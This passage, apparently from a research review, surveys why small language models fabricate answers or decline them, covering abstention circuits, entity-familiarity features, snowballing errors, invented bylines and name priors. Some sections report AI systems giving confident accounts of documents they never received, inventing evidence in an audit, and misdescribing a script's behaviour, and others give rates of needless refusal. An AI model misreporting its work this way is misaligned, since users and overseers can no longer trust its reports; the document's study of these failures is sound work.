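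Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, half of them answerable. In KUQ, a closed-book set, the unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. The other two sets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, are grounded tasks. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions are plausible, but the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue requires the model to combine several documents, and its unanswerable questions lack one of the necessary documents.

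The margin partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.811. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

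| Model (parameters) | Leaned towards answering an unanswerable question | Leaned towards declining an answerable one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 32% | 39% |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4 billion) | 34% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 41% | 25% |
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion) | 32% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 21% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) | 11% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 26% | 16% |
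| Ministral 3 (14 billion) | 36% | 9% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 16% | 37% |

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen has the lowest rate of unsupported answers (middle column), but it also leaned towards declining almost half of the questions it should have answered. The larger Ministral gave more unsupported answers but leaned towards declining fewer of the questions it should have answered. A low rate of unsupported answers may therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to tell which questions to answer. The rate also varied with the kind of question, averaging 39% on SQuAD 2.0, 33% on KUQ and only 10% on MuSiQue across the ten models.

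### Where the margin comes from

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to the most promising heads and MLP sublayers in each model. A dial at 1 leaves its part unchanged, and a dial at 0 switches it off. An optimizer set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then repeated this twice, once under steady pressure to open every dial and once under pressure to close them. A part counted as important if its dial resisted one of these pressures. Nguyen and colleagues call this method causal gating and the selected parts the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit made up a median of 5.2% of a model's parts, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B.

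On unanswerable questions, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When it abstained, the margin then dropped sharply. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and fell too late to become negative.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified parts of the circuit. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by up to three cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying it by 100 cut unsupported answers only to about 27%. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting parts by ten or more almost eliminated needless abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the abstention signals are too weak to guarantee an abstention by themselves. But multiplying by 100 creates activations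 unlike any in normal use, so the smaller increase is probably the better guide.

The labels on these parts are only loosely accurate. Causal gating classifies a part by whether it adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by the direction in which it pushes the model. Removing the "commitment-promoting" parts switched 31.7% of held-out questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what their label implies. These parts evidently contribute a lot to distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. An early push to answer followed by a weak late correction describes the timing well, but oversimplifies what each group of parts does.

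The totals can hide how much a single sublayer contributes, as the first of two worked examples shows. One KUQ question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. One MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27, so without it, and with everything else held fixed, the margin would have been slightly negative.

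In the other example, Ministral 3 3B was given a passage saying that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. When asked whose key figures *had* returned, it answered that Labour's had not. The study counts this as an unsupported answer because the question rests on a false premise, but many readers would find the reply helpful. Some of the 27% is therefore not fabrication in the ordinary sense.

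### A better rule for abstaining

If the separate contributions hold more information than their sum, a program that reads them separately should make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, and it raised the share of correct decisions on held-out questions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network that read the same number of randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit reached about 69%. This is good evidence that the circuit matters. HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's full activations, reached about 79%.

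Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, with needless abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published accuracy and recall figures imply a much smaller drop in unsupported answers, from about 30% to 25%, and the change differed greatly between the three sets.

| Question set | Unsupported answers using the margin alone | Using the trained network |
|---|---|---|
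| KUQ | 35% | 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% |

For someone mainly worried about fabrication, the network would help a lot on questions that nobody can answer, help very little on passages that lack the answer, and make things worse when a document is missing. A stricter cutoff would reduce unsupported answers but increase needless abstentions. The network still improved decisions by 6.9 points on average on two sets of questions that were not in its training data, including in two larger models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

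### How a familiar name affects the reply

When a question is about a particular person or thing, whether a model answers depends partly on whether it recognizes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognizable meaning.

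Researchers asked language models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The leading "unknown" feature was active on two invented titles, the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and the film *20 Angry Men*.

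Adding this feature to the activations of the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model made it decline almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature could make the model answer questions it normally declined. For example, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. On average, though, the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

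The features also affected recall. Turning up the "unknown" feature made later attention heads attend less to the name, so less information about it reached the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on the base model, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the instruction-tuned model. The model therefore seems to learn to distinguish known from unknown names in pretraining, and instruction tuning links that distinction to refusing.

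In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of undisclosed size from Anthropic. Any user's question seems to activate these features by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model replied "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize, it apologized and declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

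This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

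Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change the features by large amounts to see interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

An invented name can also seem familiar to a model. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognize a specific person behind 14% to 20% of invented names. This is evidence about what the models wrote, not about their activations, but a model that treats an invented name as familiar is probably less likely to decline to answer.

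Not every small model has a default refusal that a familiar name switches off. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned Polish models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters by asking them who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were. Simple statistics of the activations, taken before the model wrote anything, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of about 0.95 or more at every size. Yet the models made almost no use of this signal when answering. Among 2,520 answers there were only two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedge. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention.

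### Hallucination as an adjustable trait

Chen and colleagues' work on "persona vectors" (Anthropic, 2025) treats hallucination as a general tendency that researchers can measure and adjust, like flattery or malice. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with five pairs of opposed instructions. One instruction in each pair tells the model to show the trait, here making up information, and the other tells it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, giving 200 replies, and another model scores them from 0 to 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses the same method, keeps coherent replies that score at least 50 as examples of the trait and coherent replies that score below 50 as examples of its opposite.

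The persona vector v is the average activation over the replies that show the trait minus the average over those that don't. Researchers can measure how far a new reply's activations point in this direction, or they can change them while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations at some layer and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model invent more, and a negative α should make it invent less.

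Izawa and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with hallucination as one of six traits. Steering changed the traits, but strong steering in either direction made the text less coherent, and increasing a trait reduced coherence sooner than suppressing it. Adjusting only three attention heads preserved coherence better than adjusting all the activations at a layer. This finding is hard to interpret for hallucination because hallucination lowers the coherence score by definition, which accounts for some of the apparent loss of coherence.

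The vector also comes from replies that a model wrote after being told to invent things. The model's internal state may be slightly different when it invents a source for a user who wanted a real one. Turning the vector down might make a model less likely to invent a source, but it can't supply the real one the user wanted.

### Control or knowledge?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which the model has a signal that it should abstain but answers anyway. This fits their own questions well, because when nobody knows the answer or the passage doesn't contain it, the model has no fact to have stored and should abstain. But they explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, and most questions about obscure people, dates and publications are answerable.

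Brzezinka's results separate poor control from missing knowledge. The smallest Bielik model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones, but it described none of the 42 famous ones correctly in all five of its attempts. The 4.5-, 7- and 11-billion-parameter models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Under more lenient marking, the four models scored 6, 16, 24 and 33, from smallest to largest. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements. Better control could have made them stop earlier, but they would have needed more knowledge to give the right achievements.

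Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that a model that declines to answer may be responding to something other than its own ignorance. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year, which is an easy cue. On the 296 questions about earlier events, the model never declined and gave 156 wrong answers.

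Kazei then pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with refusal. This could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing just the opening words worked equally often. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers intact. The direction controls how a reply begins, and the facts are stored elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, a strong push produced complete refusals 87% of the time, so how often a reply that opens like a refusal ends as one varies by model.

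The control account explains least well the errors that look like knowledge inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the statement. If this greatly changed a wrong answer's probabilities, the answer rested on something the model had learned about the subject. An example would be "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", since Obama and Chicago often appear together. If blocking the name made little difference, the model was guessing and hardly using the subject at all.

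Of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers, 7,381 were guesses of this detached kind, and a classifier reading the activations at the last token could distinguish them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For the other 1,406, which were based on real associations, the AUROC was 0.69. Errors based on real associations were more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular group and 1% about the least popular.

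The two kinds of error also responded differently to training. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced detached guesses, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on the association-based errors, it declined only 33% of new ones. Training can teach a model to act on a signal it has, but for many errors about familiar people that signal is weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like one of these errors, since he and the paper are both well known in the same field.

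## Fake blog posts and invented detail in writing tasks

A model can reply "I don't know" when a user asks for a stranger's birthday. That reply doesn't fit a request for a blog post as well, because a post contains many small facts that the user hasn't asked for individually.

### How a page fills up

Blog posts have a familiar form. A title, date and byline come first, often followed by an anecdote, a statistic, an expert quotation and a link, with a few lines about the author at the end. Models learn this order in pretraining. Suppose someone asks a small model for a short post about giving up a smartphone for a month and supplies nothing else. The reply might look like this invented illustration:

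> Thirty Days Without a Smartphone
>
> 12 March 2021, by Clara Whitmore
>
> On the fourth morning I missed the 7:40 bus to the clinic because I couldn't check the timetable. According to a 2020 survey, 68% of nurses look at their phones within five minutes of waking. "The first week is withdrawal," says Dr Paul Renner, a sleep researcher in Leeds. You can read his full study here.
>
> Clara Whitmore is a nurse and writer in Leeds.

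The title implies that somebody went without a phone, so the post needs a person, and the byline supplies one. The anecdote needs a mishap, such as a missed bus. The bus needs a destination, and "the clinic" suggests that Whitmore works in health care. That makes a survey of nurses more likely than a survey of accountants, and the date makes 2020 a natural year for it. The quotation needs a speaker with some authority. The link then presents Renner's remark as a published study, which no earlier line had mentioned. By the last line, "nurse" and "Leeds" are among the most likely words.

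The model could have left out the survey, but once it has written "According to a 2020 survey", nearly every way to finish the sentence includes a finding. It might give a very high probability to some percentage coming next, but spread that probability over dozens of percentages, with none above 3%. The software still picks one, and the reader sees only "68%", without the probabilities. The model is less likely to leave a gap, because published pages seldom contain a note such as "statistic to follow".

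An early news generator called Grover, from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), made the form explicit. As *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020) explains, Grover treats an article as five fields with a joint probability:

P(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

To write one field of an article, Grover receives the other fields and a marker that opens the missing one, then generates text until it produces the closing marker. Human raters judged whether the body suited the headline, the authors and the date, so an article about an event that never happened could get full marks on all three.

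*Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* (2024) includes an example from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The prompt supplied a headline about the boxer Floyd Mayweather, a columnist's byline and the column's opening words. The model continued with a fight in which Alvarez "knocked him cold", a quotation from Mayweather's father and a Twitter account as a source. In the same sentence, it gave Mayweather's record as 45 wins and no defeats, so the knockout can't have happened.

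The form of a text can also influence a model more than what it has learned about the supposed writer. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives examples of models reviewing non-existent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. The characters don't admit that they have never seen the films.

### Whether one invention leads to another

In the smartphone post, "clinic" led to "nurse". In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that an early commitment can also lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, commercial models of undisclosed size. One question was whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, but in a separate session it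 correctly said that Hale had studied at Bowdoin.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before reasoning, and then justified whatever they had said. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false justifications as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Asking the models to reason first eliminated the errors on the senator questions. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't work out in a single step, and they only conjectured that the same thing happens in ordinary prose.

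*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested longer text from small models. Qwen3 models wrote about several hundred topics, and Claude, with web search, labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 23% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim, and 65% after an unsupported one. Much of that difference could be because the model knows some topics better than others. Among replies containing both kinds of claim, the figures were 29% and 50%. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model they were 74% and 80%, so the previous claim made little difference.

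Some parts of a topic are harder than others, so even the narrower gap doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters were writing. A larger model scored the candidate tokens, and the software lowered the probability of those on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. The best setting for each model cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti held the average disagreement constant to separate this effect from a lack of knowledge, but the larger model's scores may still have added some knowledge.

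Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found almost no snowballing in GPT-4o, a large commercial model. They put an error into the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. About 91% of the later facts were correct with or without the error. The share of wrong facts did rise with length, from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them.

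Two differences help reconcile these results. Little in a biography depends on the exact birth date, whereas much of Whitmore's post depends on her job. GPT-4o can also produce many accurate facts about Harrison Ford, while a small model writing about an obscure subject may run out of them in the first sentence.

Users can introduce the first invented detail. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a question about a picture mentions an object that isn't there, and later questions refer to that object as "it". Models tended to stay consistent with the conversation rather than with the picture.

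Passing a draft through more models may make a fabricated detail harder to catch. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a false fact passed through a four-stage chain of AI writers and editors and ended up in an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points over the chain. Checks at each handover reduced the share of fabrications that survived by 42.2 points, but made the finished text somewhat less consistent.

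### Factual writing without facts

The smartphone post had no source material behind it, and a model can also invent details when given only a name. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes answers "Who is X?" with an invented biography when X is merely a plausible name. Microsoft does not report how often this happens.

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, did count, though mostly with larger models. OpenAI models, among them the small commercial o4-mini, had drafted 366 first-person entries about her own life. They had a template, two sample days and a quotation for each entry, but not her records. Each entry centred on a memory. An AI auditor compared these scenes with her memoirs, talks and other documents:

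| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scene confirmed | 12 |
| Real person or setting, unconfirmed scene | 227 |
| No link to the records | 108 |
| Contradicted by the records | 19 |

Some entries mentioned children she doesn't have. A scene that the records don't confirm may still have happened. Other AI raters often disagreed about the categories, but rarely about whether the records confirmed a scene.

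Renze then gave the same inputs for 60 of the days to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The raters could confirm none of the 120 new scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records, with instructions to use only supported material and to say when it didn't know, the raters confirmed 10 of 60 scenes. The excerpts helped, but those for a given day may not have contained a suitable memory.

### Documents that never arrived

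Users sometimes believe the model has a document when it doesn't. The AI researcher Beth Barnes gives an example in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. The prompt introduces a blog post about language models but includes only its title, "The Future Of NLP", followed by a question about what the post says on the history of the field. The model replied that the post "mentions" the field's rapid evolution and applications such as machine translation.

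Barnes calls this "offscreen text hallucination". She attributes it to training data that includes many documents with missing text, for instance because the text was inside an image or data processing removed it. A model may therefore have learned to continue as if the missing text existed. She expects this kind of hallucination to be much easier to fix than some others. She argues that copying a quotation from the prompt and making one up involve different computations, and that it would be surprising if nobody could tell them apart.

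One reader objected that inventing the content was reasonable, because given only a title, they would have assumed the task was to make up the post unless the prompt said it contained the entire text. Another commenter agreed that the task was reasonable, but replied that people call the result a hallucination because they want to use models to answer questions about real texts. The objection explains why the model invents something, but it doesn't excuse the phrase "The post mentions", which presents the invention as a report of something the model has read.

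A link can work like a title, since web addresses often contain words from the headline. Willison (2023) described users who pasted links into ChatGPT and got convincing summaries of pages it couldn't open, in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*. OpenAI later added browsing, but sites can block it. Willison describes one such case in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*. The Verge blocked ChatGPT's browser, and when an editor there asked GPT-4o to summarize one of his articles, it made up the entire summary.

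Training can reduce this behaviour. When OpenAI removed the images from test prompts, o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both are large commercial models. The figures come from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude.

A model can notice that a file is missing and still make up an answer. In *TrustDABench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, which is above the size limit for a small model, had to count the people who appeared in both of two lists. It noted that one file was missing and then answered "0".

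Files can also arrive incomplete. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes software that extracts only the main body of a Word document and drops footers, footnotes and text boxes. In one example, the software drops a manual's pressure limit, and the model's summary gives no sign of the loss. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are also poor at spotting omissions when they are given the text. Placeholders where the text was missing helped considerably, so a model should be less likely to invent page 3 if the software inserts "page 3 could not be read".

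A model given every document may still not use them. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model checking a large batch of documents for planted nonsense reported phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of them. It supplied page numbers and "original" text for each, in the requested table format. In a session described in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), even a leading model, Claude Fable 5, made up an account of what a script did and presented it in the same tone as the accurate tables it produced from result files.

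### Text that runs on

Some invented content appears after the answer has ended, because a base model keeps generating text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 1.3-billion-parameter base model phi-1.5 typically doesn't stop properly and sometimes adds text in the style of its training data, most of which was synthetic textbook material. Given an opening about a man called Sebastien who felt gloomy in rainy London, the model described him as a successful businessman with over 20 years in the industry.

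Microsoft's *Phi-2* model card has a similar warning about a 2.7-billion-parameter successor, also released without instruction tuning. Phi-2 often follows its first answer with irrelevant text, which Microsoft attributes to training data made up mainly of textbooks. One recommended format is a conversation between Alice and Bob, in which the model writes Bob's reply. The model can go on to write Alice's next question unless the software cuts the text off after Bob's reply.

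Instruction-tuned models learn to end a reply with a special marker. A chat template adds the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. If someone runs a downloaded model with the wrong template, the prompt has a layout unfamiliar to the model, which may then not produce the ending marker the software expects. It can keep generating text as a base model would, perhaps adding a list of related posts or an author biography. This follows from how templates work. The Phi documents give warnings and examples but no rates.

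Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) includes scores for ungrounded content in conversations. The scores are not percentages, and lower is better. Phi-2 scored 1.481, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini scored 0.603. Phi-3-mini had further training for chat, but it also differs from Phi-2 in size and pretraining data, so the improvement can't be credited to the chat training alone.

### When the user wants invention

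Clara Whitmore, like Elena Hartwood, would be a character in a short story but a fabrication in a newspaper. Many readers would accept her as a typical customer in an advertisement, though the survey would still be a problem. A prompt that says only "Write a blog post" doesn't make clear which of these standards applies.

Even detailed instructions can conflict. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a test of software that detects machine-written text, told models to write as seasoned journalists and uphold "integrity, accuracy". The same prompt told them to replace placeholders for names, places and dates with "fictitious details to enhance realism", and doing so would break the first instruction.

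A scorer who penalizes every unsupported statement would therefore fail good fiction. Excusing all anecdotes could let an invented patient in a health article go unnoticed. One commenter on Barnes's post suggested counting only unsupported inferences that the prompt doesn't ask for, but with a blog post the scorer has to guess whether the prompt asks for them. Many anecdotes are also impossible to check, because no public record covers events like a particular nurse missing a bus.

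### Measured rates in long-form text

Researchers mostly avoid these difficulties by testing models on biographies and encyclopedic topics, where they can check each claim separately. The invented blog posts and summaries described above are individual examples, and the rates below may not apply to them.

Chakrabarti used 64 biography prompts, 401 open-ended LongFact++ prompts, and 48 subjects that people had asked chatbots about. Half of those subjects had no Wikipedia page. The table shows the average share of claims for which the checker found no support, calculated from the published support rates.

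| Model (parameters) | Biographies | Open-ended topics | Subjects from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 91% | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 87% | 48% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 53% | 35% | 64% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 33% | 31% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 69% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 46% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 24% | 39% | 62% |
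| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 57% | 41% | 72% |

The choice of prompts matters about as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 did far better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on biographies but slightly worse on open-ended topics.

In Chakrabarti's paper, bigger models start a reply with much lower error rates, but the title and abstract present them as less reliable because those rates rise more steeply relative to where they start. On the open-ended topics, the published figures imply that the error rate rises from 63% to about 72% for the smallest Qwen3 and from 19% to about 34% for the 14-billion-parameter one, so the larger model is still far more accurate at the end.

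Accuracy also varies by language. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), about 41% of the claims in Qwen3.5-4B's English biographies were correct, compared with 27% in Hindi. One round of further training raised the Hindi figure to 34%, but the model then made only 3.4 claims per biography instead of 11.7, so the number of correct claims per biography fell from 3.2 to 1.1.

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model of undisclosed size, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model started with one subject and followed the links it created. In a random sample, an AI judge found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% contradicted, and could not settle 30.5%. The supported share fell from 94% for subjects one link from the start to 56% for those six links away, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less.

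Saeed and Razniewski attribute the fall to a shortage of evidence about obscure subjects rather than a rise in falsehoods. That may be right for many of the claims, but a low contradiction rate is weak evidence against fabrication, because reference works rarely record that a person or society does not exist. Claims about invented people or societies would therefore mostly be among the 30.5%.

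## Invented people, bylines and author details

When a model supplies a name for a byline or an expert, it may invent a person, such as Clara Whitmore. It may also attach false details to a real person or work, such as the wrong authors to a real paper.

### The same few names

When a language model invents a person, it often reuses a few names, a tendency called a name prior. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this tendency in 20 commercial models (nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini). One set of 30 prompts asked for a single made-up expert, for example in a short biography of a marine biologist. Most of the models also received another 30 prompts that asked for two people who work together.

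Every prompt asked for fictional people, so the answers were not fabrications. They show which names a model is likely to use when it invents someone for a reader who expects a real person. The table gives results for six Claude models, including the small commercial model Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Elena Vasquez in one-person answers | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in two-person answers |
|---|---|---|
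| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, so 23% is seven answers, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The fall from 20 answers in Sonnet 4 to two in Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance, but the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as evidence that Anthropic suppressed the names in newer releases. A change in training data could have had the same effect.

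Other companies' models repeat different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its one-person answers and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of its two-person answers. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, but in at most 23% of answers and without regularly pairing it with another name.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that some models produce couples, not just separate favourite names. Taken together, the Claude results support this. Vasquez and Chen appeared together in 26 of the 270 two-person answers, compared with about 13 expected if each model had chosen the two names independently. The evidence from Sonnet 4 alone is weaker, because both names were so common that chance would produce about five joint appearances, and there were seven. But Chen appeared in nine of Sonnet 4's two-person answers and none of its one-person answers,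 so the model does seem to use the name for the second character.

The invented person's job also affects which name a model picks. In a test by Jochen Voss that Brzozowski and Chung cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 attempts. The same model never used that name in the 30 one-person answers, most of which were about scientists.

The origin of the names is less clear. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times across 26 book descriptions in a public collection of science fiction. That could explain the surname, but not why Gemini so often puts "Aris" in front of it.

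### Invented experts on the web

People spread invented names when they publish a model's text without changing the names. Brzozowski and Chung found a team page on a Spanish-language volcano website that introduced Elena Vasquez, who had supposedly spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, and Marcus Chen, supposedly a veteran of eleven eruptions. A website template included Vasquez as a sample customer, so her name can appear on a site whose owner never used a language model.

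Many of the other pages were for novels and audio dramas, where an invented name does no harm. Real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen also exist, so Brzozowski and Chung checked whether anyone with the name worked in the stated field at the stated institution. In the cases they document, they found nobody.

The largest group of records came from Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives uploads a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that published papers have. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles they had seen alongside invented authors, and got 1,661 results. Six were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 named journals that don't exist and gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% were registered in March and April 2026, according to the DOI registry's timestamps.

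Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 records, less than 5% of the total, although the search had not included her name. Liam Chen was next with 74, but his name was not among those that any tested model produced most often. The false journals and dates are strong evidence of fraud, but the names don't identify the model behind most of the records. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records.

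Invented experts also turn up in news stories. In June 2026 Techdirt republished a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF staff members within two months. One story was about police cameras, a subject a reporter might well call EFF about, but another was about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published a story quoting an invented EFF executive director.

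One of the five was called Sarah Chen, a name that appeared in 13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's one-person answers. Many real people also have that name, so it is weak evidence that a particular model, or any model, wrote the story.

### How a name gets into a small model

Brzozowski and Chung tested no open models. The closest measurement for small ones comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately taught models false facts. They had Claude Sonnet write documents on five subjects and fine-tuned models on each subject separately. Claude repeatedly presented a Dr Elena Rodriguez as the expert, on subjects as different as Roman concrete and drug approval, although the researchers had not meant to teach the models about her.

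Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tried to recover the training material from four of these models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and the much larger Qwen3 32B. They left out the usual chat markers and gave each model an empty prompt or a single word to continue, such as "The" or "In". At each step they compared the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the model before fine-tuning:

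score = (1 + β) · log p_tuned − β · log p_original

With β set to 1, as in the main experiments, a token's chance of being chosen is proportional to p_tuned² / p_original. Suppose "Elena" has a probability of 2% in the fine-tuned model and 0.1% in the original, while an ordinary word has 10% in both. In normal sampling from the fine-tuned model, the ordinary word is five times as likely as "Elena". The formula gives "Elena" a weight of 0.4 and the ordinary word 0.1, so "Elena" becomes four times as likely. A further rule excludes any token whose probability in the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's.

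The table shows how often Rodriguez appeared in the training documents and in the 200 texts generated for each subject, 50 from each model.

| Subject | Training documents naming her | Generated texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code review | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

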